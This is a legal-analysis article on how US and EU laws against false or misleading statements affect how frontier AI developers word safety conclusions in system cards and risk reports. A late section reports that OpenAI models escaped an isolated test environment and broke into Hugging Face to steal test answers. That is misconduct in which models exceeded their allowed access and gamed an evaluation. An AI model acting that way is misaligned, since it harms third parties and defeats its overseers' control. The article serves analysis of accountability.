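# Legal liability for explicit AI safety claims and its effect on the wording of safety reports

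## What is a stated safety conclusion, and what makes a statement legally false?

A stated safety conclusion is a developer's explicit judgement that the risk from an AI model is below some level, or that the safeguards around the model are adequate. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and publish much of what they find. Some report only the test results, while others also state what the results mean for safety. Several bodies of law penalise false or misleading statements, and a developer worried about those laws can use vaguer wording or leave the conclusion out.

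An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a developer sets a model a dangerous task in ten stages, lets it try 20 times, and sees it complete three stages in its best attempt. The developer could report this at five strengths:

1. The bare result: "In the best of 20 attempts, the model completed 3 of 10 stages."
2. A firm conclusion: "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk."
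3. A conclusion with grounds and confidence: "We are about 90% confident that the model could not take a novice through all ten stages, because it never got past stage three and two outside experts saw no sign that it was close."
4. A no-evidence statement: "We found no evidence that the model can complete the task."
5. A cannot-rule-out statement: "We cannot rule out that the model could help someone complete the task."

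The bare result is a claim about a past event, so only the record of that event can prove it wrong, for example if the logs show a fourth completed stage or only 12 attempts. Events after release can't make it false, even if another team gives the model better tools next month and gets it through all ten stages.

A firm conclusion is far easier to prove wrong. A catastrophe that could not have happened without the model would disprove it, and so would a trial in which novices finished the task with the model and failed without it, provided that the task really leads to catastrophic harm. Much depends on what "catastrophic" means. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible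 Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term in its plain meaning and leaves statutory thresholds to separate compliance documents. The plain meaning leaves more room for argument than a numerical threshold, which critics can check. Years without a catastrophe do not prove the firm conclusion right, since a risk can be real and never lead to harm.

The conclusion with grounds and confidence is the most informative wording, but it can also be shown wrong in the most ways. The novice trial would refute the judgement. A log showing that the model reached stage five would refute one of the grounds, as would a letter in which one of the experts objected. An internal memo putting the confidence at 50% would show that the developer did not believe its own figure. Someone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single failure would not discredit the 90% figure, though four failures in ten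 such judgements would.

The statement "we found no evidence" is about the developer's search rather than the model. It is false only if the developer had already found evidence, such as a transcript in which the model finished the task. A later disaster would not make it false. The statement can be true whether the developer ran two attempts or two thousand, so readers learn little from it unless the developer also describes the search.

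The wording "we cannot rule out" is close to unfalsifiable, meaning so loose that no later event or evidence could show it to be wrong. It is consistent with harm occurring or not occurring, so a critic would have to show that the developer could have excluded the possibility at the time. Hedged wording qualifies a claim, and the same hedged sentence may express real uncertainty or only protect the author. A statement that a danger cannot be ruled out does have practical consequences if the developer has also undertaken to add safeguards against any danger it cannot exclude.

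### Reports that list and reports that argue

Developers make such statements in safety frameworks and safety reports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. A safety report is any document in which a developer reports on the risks of its models, such as the "system card" that usually accompanies a new model. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large frontier developers must publish a framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

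A safety report can be a compilation of results. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of model tests, shows what a careful compilation contains. For each capability, the report gives the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method, along with the languages and kinds of input covered, so that other researchers can repeat the test. In the invented example, such a report would give the ten stages, the 20 attempts, the prompts and the tools, and it could end without stating a conclusion about safety.

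An argued report also draws a conclusion. Its most developed form is the safety case, which engineers in Britain's nuclear industry have used since the 1960s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four components: objectives that the system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Here the objective might be that the model gives novices no serious help with the task. The 20 attempts are evidence, and the scope might be this version of the model with these tools. To argue from a result of three stages out of ten that the model meets the objective, someone still has to explain why the ten stages resemble the real task, why 20 attempts are enough, and why a user could not do the other seven stages unaided.

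Safety cases sometimes skip that step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. It also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher cited in the paper, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. He holds that the format has bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The case for argued reports is that readers can see the weak points of an explicit argument, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* also maintains. Readers given only a list of evidence have to build the argument themselves, usually with less information than the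 developer has.

Anthropic has committed to both formats, issuing system cards with new models and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all the models it has publicly deployed. The two share much of their content, but Anthropic's own policy requires a Risk Report to state safety conclusions: an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, an overall assessment, and an explanation of whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

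### Five kinds of statement

Either sort of report can mix several kinds of statement, and what would make each one false differs.

The record of a test shows whether a measured result, such as 3 of 10 stages, is true or false. A judgement of risk goes beyond the record, so two competent people can study the same 20 attempts and disagree about the risk. The firm conclusion and the conclusion with grounds are both judgements of risk, even though they sound different.

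A report of compliance compares the developer's conduct with a rule, often its own framework, as in "We tested this model as our framework requires." Sometimes compliance is a plain matter of fact. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, for example, and the dates show whether that rule was met. Other times it depends on judgement. The same policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that certain catastrophes will not become significantly more likely, and whether an argument is strong is a matter of judgement. California law prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A separate prohibition bars large frontier developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks.

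A forecast, such as "No user will get this model past stage three within a year," concerns the future. If a user does so within the year, the forecast has failed, but that alone does not show that the developer misstated anything when it wrote the sentence. A promise, such as "We will not release a model that completes six stages," also concerns the future, although the speaker largely controls whether it is kept. Breaking the promise later is a breach, but the promise was deceptive from the start only if the developer never meant to keep it.

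Developers often mark these differences. Anthropic promises that it "will" publish Risk Reports. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress. It also makes a hedged forecast, saying that it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the industry on some of the dangers it lists but cannot make guarantees.

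### The legal vocabulary

Most of the legal concepts here come from cases about ordinary products and company shares. The Supreme Court gave the best-known illustration of the difference between fact and opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. In the Court's example, "the coffee is hot" is a statement of fact that expresses certainty, while "I think the coffee is hot" is an opinion that conveys that the speaker may be wrong.

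A statement is false if it does not match the facts, even if the speaker is not at fault. The Supreme Court gave the example of a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released a sharper one a month earlier. Her statement is false. If she had said "I believe" and meant it, she would have made no false statement of fact, though an opinion can still mislead in other ways.

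Puffery is praise or aspiration too general for a reasonable person to rely on. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably an example from an AI company. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, generally doesn't pursue puffery, but it isn't always obvious what qualifies. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) described a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The agency rejected the defence because the phrase, together with the seller's other exaggerations, made the antenna seem better than its rivals.

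A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) distinguishes it from a pure omission, where the speaker says nothing. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Keeping quiet about it is a pure omission, while telling the parents that they "had dessert" is a half-truth. A developer would be telling a half-truth if it published the 3 of 10 result but withheld a second run in which the model, with better tools, completed nine.

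The Supreme Court's decision in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) illustrates two further concepts, materiality and scienter. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, which brought in about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who sued, doctors and researchers had told the company of more than ten users who had lost their sense of smell. On 2 February 2004, after a news report about the complaints, Matrixx announced that trials had "well established" the safety of the active ingredient, and that no clinical trial of such gels had produced a report of lost smell. On 19 February it reported that an expert panel had found "insufficient scientific evidence" to tell whether the ingredient affected smell. Within 17 days, the company had made statements about one product that were close to the firm conclusion, the no-evidence statement and the cannot-rule-out statement.

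A statement or omission is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person the law protects. Matrixx argued that reports of harm could not be material to investors until there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court disagreed, and asked whether a reasonable investor would have seen the missing facts as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. The justices reasoned that investors might act on evidence that is not statistically significant, since doctors and regulators do. Matrixx's share price suggests that investors did. It fell from $13.55 to $11.97 on the first news report, recovered to $13.40 after the denial, and dropped to $9.94 when a television programme featured one doctor's findings. In consumer cases, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material.

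Scienter means that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. A developer that publishes "3 of 10" while holding a log that shows nine has scienter, and an engineer who honestly miscounts does not. In *Matrixx*, the investors pointed out that the company had dismissed the reports without any study of its own to disprove the link. The Supreme Court found this enough for the lawsuit to continue, but did not find that Matrixx had committed fraud. It assumed without deciding that deliberate recklessness is enough to establish scienter.

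### Who can act on a false statement

Which of these elements apply depends on who brings the case. California's attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law through civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted. Other authorities and private parties bring cases under different laws, which broadly require them to show the following.

| Who can act | What they must broadly show |
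|---|---|
| State attorney general, under California's frontier AI law | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. |
| Federal agency: the FTC, under consumer protection law | A statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material to the consumer's choice. |
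| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, which includes giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it asks. |
| Consumer, under state consumer law | A deceptive statement and, in most states, a loss that resulted from it. |
| Investor, under securities law | For fraud under Rule 10b-5: a material misstatement or half-truth, scienter, reliance, and a loss that the deception caused. For a share offering under section 11: a material misstatement or omission in the registration statement, with no need to prove intent. |

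An innocent miscount has different consequences under each of these laws. Suppose the logs show five completed stages and the published figure is three. The statement is false no matter who challenges it. An investor who sued under Rule 10b-5 would fail for lack of scienter. Under section 11, the company could not defeat an investor's claim by showing that the mistake was honest, provided that the figure was material and appeared in the registration statement. The FTC would ask what a reasonable consumer would have understood from the number and whether it mattered to the purchase. In California, the developer could invoke the good-faith exemption. Since nobody disputes its honesty, the argument would be about whether a reasonable developer would have checked the logs.

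## Can a safety conclusion break the laws written for frontier AI?

A safety conclusion can break California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including "the model does not pose a catastrophic risk" if that is wrong. A wrong conclusion does not automatically lead to a penalty, because the law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes and only one official can enforce it. New York and the European Union also have frontier AI laws, but their rules on false information seem to apply mainly to what developers tell regulators.

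### Whom and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer meets that definition and, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

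The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to both classes of developer, but the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises the penalties the same way in its WSGR Data Advisor. A company with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model's ability to help with a biological weapon would therefore break the law but face no fine under it. Its employees who work on the most serious risks could still report the violation to the attorney general, and SB 53 would protect them from retaliation.

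The ban covers any "statement", so it applies to a chief executive's interview or social media post as well as to a system card. The model doesn't have to be on the market either, so a developer could break the law by misdescribing the dangers of a model that only its own staff use.

SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic only if the model contributes to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The ban probably covers a claim that a model could not attack a power grid on its own. It probably doesn't cover a claim that the model won't help a human hacker steal customer records, because a person would direct the attack and the damage would likely be far below $1 billion.

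This definition also makes a firm conclusion harder to prove wrong. SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, and it excludes dangers from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere. After a catastrophe, a developer that had denied any catastrophic risk could argue that nobody could have foreseen it, so the denial was true in the statutory sense. Most readers would have understood the denial more broadly, so a developer that relies on the narrow meaning without giving the definition risks misleading them.

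### When is a wrong conclusion excusable?

If the developer from the invented example, whose model completed three of ten stages, published the firm conclusion and the attorney general sued, the state would probably find it easier to show that the sentence was misleading than false. Proving it false might take a disaster or a study with novices. To show that it was misleading, the state could point to something the developer knew and left out, such as an outside expert's warning that the ten stages were too hard a test of the real danger.

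The false or misleading part must also be material. SB 53 does not define "material", and no investor or buyer is involved whose decision a court could use as the measure. The law's stated purpose is to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, so a court might ask whether the truth would have changed how officials or the public responded to the model. Under that test, an error in reporting that the model completed three stages might not be material if it had completed four, but surely would be if it had completed nine.

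A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that a model is harmless, but never had anyone test it, meets only the first condition. A company that publishes a conclusion its own staff doubt fails the first condition, even if its tests are excellent and another company could have reached that conclusion honestly. The relevant circumstances are those at the time of the statement, so a new technique that raises the model's score a year later should not count against the statement. It is less clear what happens when a developer leaves an old conclusion on its website after learning that it is wrong.

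Other parts of SB 53 create records that could settle whether a safety claim was made in good faith. A large frontier developer must give its safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with anyone the report accuses. When it redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted text for five years. Executives who had received three quarterly warnings about a model would struggle to show that they honestly believed it was safe.

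Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. The cap applies per violation, but the law has no rule for counting violations, so five misleading sentences in one system card might be one violation or five. The California law's duties also apply on top of those under other laws, so paying the penalty doesn't protect a developer from a consumer or securities case about the same sentence.

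### Does the conclusion add exposure?

A developer that publishes only results has already made statements about catastrophic risk, and it is liable if it invents a figure or hides a worse one. Adding a conclusion creates another statement that someone can challenge, but the exemption limits the extra liability to conclusions that the developer did not believe or had no reasonable basis for. A developer that tested properly and believes its conclusion therefore faces little extra risk of liability under the law, although it may still have to go through an investigation to show that its conclusion was honest and reasonable.

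Leaving the conclusion out also carries risks. If staff have privately concluded that the model could probably take a novice through all ten stages, publishing only "3 of 10" is a half-truth, because it leaves readers with the opposite impression.

The conclusion may also be compulsory. With each new model, a large frontier developer must publish summaries that include the results of its risk assessments. If the framework requires staff to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, their decision is arguably one of those results. A report without it could be non-compliant, which also carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, not omissions. A developer that omits a required conclusion out of caution could therefore lose the protection it would have had for stating an honest but mistaken one.

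How much this matters depends on the framework, which each developer writes for itself. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, but sets no standard for how precise they must be. It also has no certification duty like the one in SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A developer can therefore write a framework that never calls for a clear decision, which leaves it with none to report.

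### How the bill changed

The July 2025 draft would have put more pressure on developers than the final law does to state clear conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed that month to amendments requiring developers to publish whether a model had reached a danger threshold, why the evidence led to the stated results, and why they decided to release the model. The final law leaves out all three requirements. From 2030, independent auditors would also have checked whether each company complied with its safety protocol (the draft's term for a framework). Their reports would have listed any passages in the protocol that were too unclear to determine compliance.

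All of this was gone by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. He dropped the audits, added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Those two figures don't fully describe the reduction, because in July the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that created a serious danger. A serious danger meant a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Most other violations had far lower limits.

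| False statement by a large developer | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | Up to $10,000, or $100,000 if it created a serious danger | Exempt |
| Honest but unreasonable | Up to $10,000, or $100,000 if it created a serious danger | Up to $1 million |
| Knowingly false, no serious danger | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Knowingly false, serious danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $10 million for each repeat | Up to $1 million |

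The changes therefore benefited the worst liars and developers whose mistakes were reasonable. For a company that was honest but careless, the maximum penalty rose as much as a hundredfold. Such a company also lost a chance to escape the penalty, because the final law dropped the 30 days that the July draft gave developers to correct a first violation of the least serious kind. Three industry groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, had asked for at least 60 days. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and said it could punish developers acting in good faith for technical mistakes. The exemption addresses that complaint for statements, but not for late or missing documents.

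### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity.

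OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. A model has High capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI gave the model three tests: a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, on which it scored 90%, and a simulated computer network to attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. But OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because none of the tests included the active defences of a hardened network. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded on social media, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high'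 for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The words "cannot rule out" mattered here because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that the company treats as High, and the dispute was over which safeguards applied. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special protections for models with high cyber risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project took this to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the protections, and said that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

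OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, which it said required the protections only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

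Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, follow it or change it, and not lie about it.

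### Would SB 53 have reached OpenAI's statements?

A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws. The company did not deny that the law applied to it.

The attorney general would first need a statement to challenge. That expression of confidence is one candidate, but the first page of the system card has a more specific one, where OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as High, "activating the associated safeguards". That statement was false if the associated safeguards include the disputed protections, but true if OpenAI's reading of its framework is correct, so a court would have to interpret the clause before deciding.

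Even if the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI could argue that it misled nobody. The system card set out the narrower interpretation, so anyone who read that far could see which protections the company considered unnecessary. This is a fairly good defense against the charge of deception, although readers who saw only the opening page could still have been misled.

Materiality would probably be the easiest element for the state to prove. The protections are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, and SB 53 lists evading a developer's control as one of three ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

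Good faith would depend on OpenAI's internal records. The company would have a solid defence if staff had understood the clause in the narrower way since they wrote it, but not if messages showed that they had expected to need the protections and adopted the narrower reading as the release approached. Reasonableness is harder to predict. The ambiguity helps OpenAI, since two sensible people could read the clause differently, but its case is weakened because it relied on the absence of long-range autonomy without a direct test for it.

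The attorney general could also bring a case without proving that any statement was false. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer is liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, again up to $1 million per violation, and the good-faith exemption does not apply. The state would need to show only that the framework required the protections and that OpenAI did not have them. The company's honesty would affect at most the size of the penalty, so OpenAI would have gained little by leaving the sentence about safeguards out of the system card. The framework's loose wording protected OpenAI, and the auditors in the July draft would have had to report that defect.

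The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced a case about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Later accusations and the lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment that should have been isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 attorneys general cite Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 hostile actions. They also allege that OpenAI learned its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

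The break-in revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that the models had worked alone for days and clearly had long-range autonomy, so the protections that OpenAI had considered unnecessary for GPT-5.3-Codex should now be in place. This does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older model.

It also raised a new question about OpenAI's stated conclusion that GPT-5.6 was High for cybersecurity, the lower of its two danger levels. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several specialists said the models looked Critical instead, a level at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported the specialists, but that OpenAI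 could argue otherwise. The Critical threshold refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. A prosecutor arguing that the High rating was false would face the same difficulty.

Since the start of 2026, SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. The article's description of the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment was accurate only before then. Some companies, including Anthropic, limit what the requirement covers by keeping a separate compliance document.

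The break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relies on reporting by Politico. This is apparently because the law generally requires a reportable incident to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is for a model that deceives its own developer to defeat the developer's controls, and only if this clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

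The false-statement provision could apply even if the escape itself was not reportable. The attorney general could sue a developer that had assured the public it always kept dangerous models sealed off during tests, if the developer had known this was untrue.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Unlike the February dispute, this one can mostly be settled by checking whether a document exists. If the group is right, OpenAI could be liable for failing to publish a safety conclusion.

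In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and at the end of September the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

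Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges deceptive safety claims and public nuisance. California had laws against both long before SB 53, so these descriptions alone do not show that the suit is a first test of the new provision. The 15 other attorneys general also relied on older law in their August letter, which cites consumer protection and data privacy statutes. They asked OpenAI to preserve its internal material on any public statements about the intrusion.

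No court is known to have applied SB 53's false-statement provision. The meaning of "materially", the burden of proof for the exemption and the way to count violations remain unsettled.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, divide its requirements into public and confidential disclosures. Developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report, for which a system card is enough. They must also send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, and confidential reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

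Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, mention the ban on materially false or misleading statements in connection with the confidential documents. If the ban covers only those documents, stating a safety conclusion in a public system card would add no exposure under this rule, but stating it in a quarterly summary would. California's provision is broader and covers statements to anyone. However, the article is a short guide for companies, and the statute itself may distinguish less clearly between public and confidential documents.

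The article also doesn't mention a good-faith defence, though New York may still have one. Without one, a developer that honestly told the state "we are confident that this model could not help a novice" would be liable if the statement proved materially wrong, unless the state also had to show that the developer knew it was wrong or had been careless. Sending only test results would then be much safer. If New York has a defence like California's, stating the conclusion would add about as little legal risk as it does in California.

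The confidential summaries could create liability under other laws. Pao and colleagues warn that regulators and investors may compare what a company files under AI laws with what it tells the public. Suppose a developer tells New York in a confidential summary that it is seriously worried about a model, but publishes only a reassuring table of scores. An accurate summary would then be evidence that the table was a half-truth.

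### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act penalises companies for giving misleading information to the authorities, but it has no general ban on false public statements about AI risk. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand information from any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market (a "provider"). Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets a lower limit, generally €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading answers to national authorities.

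Like California's exemption, the requirement of intent or negligence should protect a developer that was honest and careful. But the Act also penalises incomplete information, which makes silence riskier. If a provider is asked about its model's dangers and gives test scores but withholds its own assessment of them, its answer may be incomplete. No court has decided whether a risk judgement that turns out to be wrong counts as "incorrect" information.

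Many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must also reach a safety conclusion because they have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories must decide in advance what level of each risk they would accept, with a margin for error, and may go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

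They must then defend that decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and naming the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In the invented example, the developer might write that its conclusion depends on the model never getting past stage five, even with better tools. This wording makes the conclusion falsifiable, because the developer has named a result that would overturn it.

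A signatory that leaves out a conclusion breaks a commitment under the code, but stating it increases the company's legal exposure if it was careless or dishonest in reaching it. The public may see little of the report, because signatories send the full version to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

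## Can consumer protection law reach a safety report?

Consumer protection law can probably apply to a safety report if the developer uses the report, or its conclusion, to help sell a product. These laws cover deceptive claims about almost anything on the market, include developers of every size, and mostly lack SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes. But no known court ruling has held a developer liable for a sentence in a system card. Florida's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of lying about safety, relies on advertisements and web pages.

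### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC defines these as representations or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. The agency doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

Who counts as a reasonable consumer depends on the audience. The FTC would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Likewise, AI researchers reading a system card know that "below our High threshold" refers to a scale the company drew up itself. If the company put the same phrase on its sign-up page, the FTC would judge it by how ordinary users understood it, and some might reasonably read it as "safe". A seller is responsible for a reasonable but false reading even when another reasonable reading is true, and accurate small print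 does not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a seller must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, meaning one that someone could test, before making it. If the seller refers to particular evidence, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that evidence. Otherwise the agency weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting proof, and how much proof experts in the field consider reasonable. A developer could not defend a claim that its model is safe with tests it ran after making the claim.

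This makes a stated safety conclusion much easier to attack. It may be impossible to prove that a model poses a catastrophic risk, but the FTC would only have to prove that the developer lacked adequate grounds for denying it, even if the developer honestly believed the denial. Deciding what counts as adequate grounds is harder, because AI researchers have no settled standard of proof for such claims. The severity of a catastrophe is a reason to set a demanding standard, but the tests are costly and difficult, which is a reason to set a looser one.

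In 2025, the FTC applied the rule to a numerical claim. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool's underlying model was effective only at classifying academic writing, and that independent tests on general text had found it to be 53% accurate. Workado settled and agreed not to make accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

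The FTC's sanctions for a first offence are mild. It usually cannot fine a company for an ordinary deceptive claim, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* removed its main way of recovering consumers' money in the federal courts. The FTC typically obtains an order against future deception, and a company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

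### How state laws differ

Every state has a deceptive-practices law, and many attorneys general can seek penalties for a first offence. Florida's test closely resembles the FTC's. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the state must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. To obtain a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, the state must also show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

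Other states have different rules about what the seller must have known. New Mexico's law covers statements that a seller makes "knowingly", but its courts also apply it to sellers who would have learned the truth through reasonable diligence. Colorado requires knowledge or recklessness for many false claims. A developer that carelessly reached a safety conclusion but sincerely believed it could therefore face penalties in Florida and New Mexico but might escape them in Colorado. If the developer had been careful and was still wrong, Florida could ask a court to order it to stop making the claim but would struggle to get a penalty.

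The other main difference is reliance, which means that the person suing acted on the statement. In Texas, a consumer who sues over a deceptive statement must have relied on it, but the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone did. New York's general deceptive-practices law doesn't require reliance even from consumers, who must instead show that a materially misleading practice injured them. This matters for safety reports because hardly any users read a chatbot's system card before choosing it.

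### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of the ten counts rely on the state's deceptive-practices law. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. The complaint is mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users and the people around them, including suicides, shootings and dangerous medical advice. Little of it is about catastrophic risk.

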